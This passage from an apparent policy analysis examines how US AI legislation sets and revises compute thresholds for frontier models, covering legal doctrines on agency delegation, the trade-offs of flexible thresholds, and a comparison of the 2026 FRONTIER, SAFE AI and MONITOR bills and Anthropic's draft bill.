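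Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly delegate the definition to an agency. Justice Kagan's dissent warned that courts would now "play a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI, but *Legal Considerations* argues that this somewhat overstates the decision's effect, because a law that told an agency to define a particular term would probably be unaffected. How much the agency can correct depends heavily on the wording of the delegation. SB 1047 would have let an agency change only the number of operations. President Biden's executive order let the Commerce Department choose the "technical conditions", which could have included a capability test. A statute meant to outlast compute as a measure needs this broader kind of wording. It might authorise the agency to "raise, lower or replace" the threshold so that it keeps identifying models capable of a stated kind of harm.

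Very broad delegations also carry legal risks. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law under which an agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until developers find a way to build powerful models with very little compute. The agency then adds a capability threshold. A sceptical court might hold that a general power to set technical conditions wasn't clear enough to justify licensing a whole new class of models.

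The nondelegation doctrine is a smaller obstacle for now. It requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has only twice struck down statutes for lacking one, both times in 1935. A majority kept that lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Stating in the statute the harm the threshold is meant to track would help under both doctrines, because it would give the agency a goal and make it harder to argue that Congress never intended the change.

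### What flexibility costs

A developer that starts planning a training run in January needs to know which rules will apply when the run ends in September. If officials can lower the threshold in June, the developer has to prepare for duties that may never arise, or risk a delay after it has paid for the chips. This removes some of the predictability that made a number attractive. A long transition period restores it, but the outdated threshold still applies until that period ends.

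How the EU will use its power to designate individual models is even harder to predict. A small developer can calculate its training compute, but it would have to guess whether the Commission will decide that its model has an impact equivalent to that of the best models. Published criteria and a right to reconsideration reduce the risk that officials will single out a company unfairly, but they don't let the company know the decision in advance.

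Flexibility also moves decisions from elected legislators to agency officials. The seemingly technical choice between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ determines whether the law covers dozens of companies or a handful. Notice and comment is slow, but it lets outsiders see the agency's reasons and object to them, so a legislature that wants faster changes has to give up some of that scrutiny.

Officials who have the power to correct a threshold can also use it to disable the threshold. A government that dislikes an AI law but can't repeal it could raise the threshold to 10³⁰ operations and exempt everybody. A legislature could guard against this by letting an agency move the number by up to a factor of ten in either direction and keeping larger changes for itself. At threefold progress a year, a factor of ten would be enough for about two years, so the legislature would still have to revisit the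 threshold regularly, but not every time the technology changed.

### The proposals in Congress

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would cover foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for developers that also pass its revenue and spending tests. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could change those numbers. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow". Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

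As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill gives the Under Secretary only narrow power to change the thresholds. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish the result, but can only raise them. Any increase must go through notice and comment, then wait at least 180 days before taking effect. The Under Secretary must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although those are usually a reason to lower a threshold.

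The clause that grants this power also has a small drafting error. It refers to definitions by letter, such as "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered. A court would almost certainly conclude that Congress meant the twelfth definition. The error is still worth fixing, because the clause determines who may redefine a frontier model and lawyers could exploit the mistake.

The July bill makes its tests much easier to correct than its trigger, a threshold that can only go up. Federally licensed independent organisations would assess the very largest developers. To get a license, an organisation has to explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and the Under Secretary must revoke the license if the methods become obsolete. The assessors would ask whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That question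 is close to the bill's purpose and contains no number. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". This is a good argument for the licensed assessors, but it applies equally well against the bill's threshold.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two rivals, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has also been circulating a draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the draft's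 main terms.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The new regulator could block it |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block its release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who need no license | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

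The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most room to adapt. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, as Targeted News Service reports, the draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors call the companies they have in mind "frontier labs", without giving a number, and Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes".

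According to Hashim and colleagues, models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could also hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to model development. Training compute is one such input, and pretraining loss is one possible measure of capability, so officials could impose either kind of limit without Congress having to choose a number. A power that large would be an obvious target for a challenge under the major questions doctrine, but it is easier to defend because the draft grants it explicitly.

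Its weakness is the delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress included a compute threshold meant to track a fixed ability, it would be about five times too high by then, for the same reason as in an 18-month rulemaking. Until then, the emergency power matters more, and it is close to a direct rule because, as Jacobs describes it, it applies to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", however much compute went into them.

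The MONITOR Act would license advanced models one at a time, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If a crude trigger caught a harmless model, that model could still be approved and sold, but the developer of a dangerous model that the trigger missed would never have to apply for a licence.

Anthropic's draft makes danger itself the test for blocking a model. The government would have to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which is very hard to do before anything has gone wrong. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

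The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic has called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The three bills from members of Congress leave stronger state laws in place, so correction doesn't have to come from the bills' own definitions. If a federal threshold became too high and Congress failed to lower it, California or New York could still adopt a lower one.
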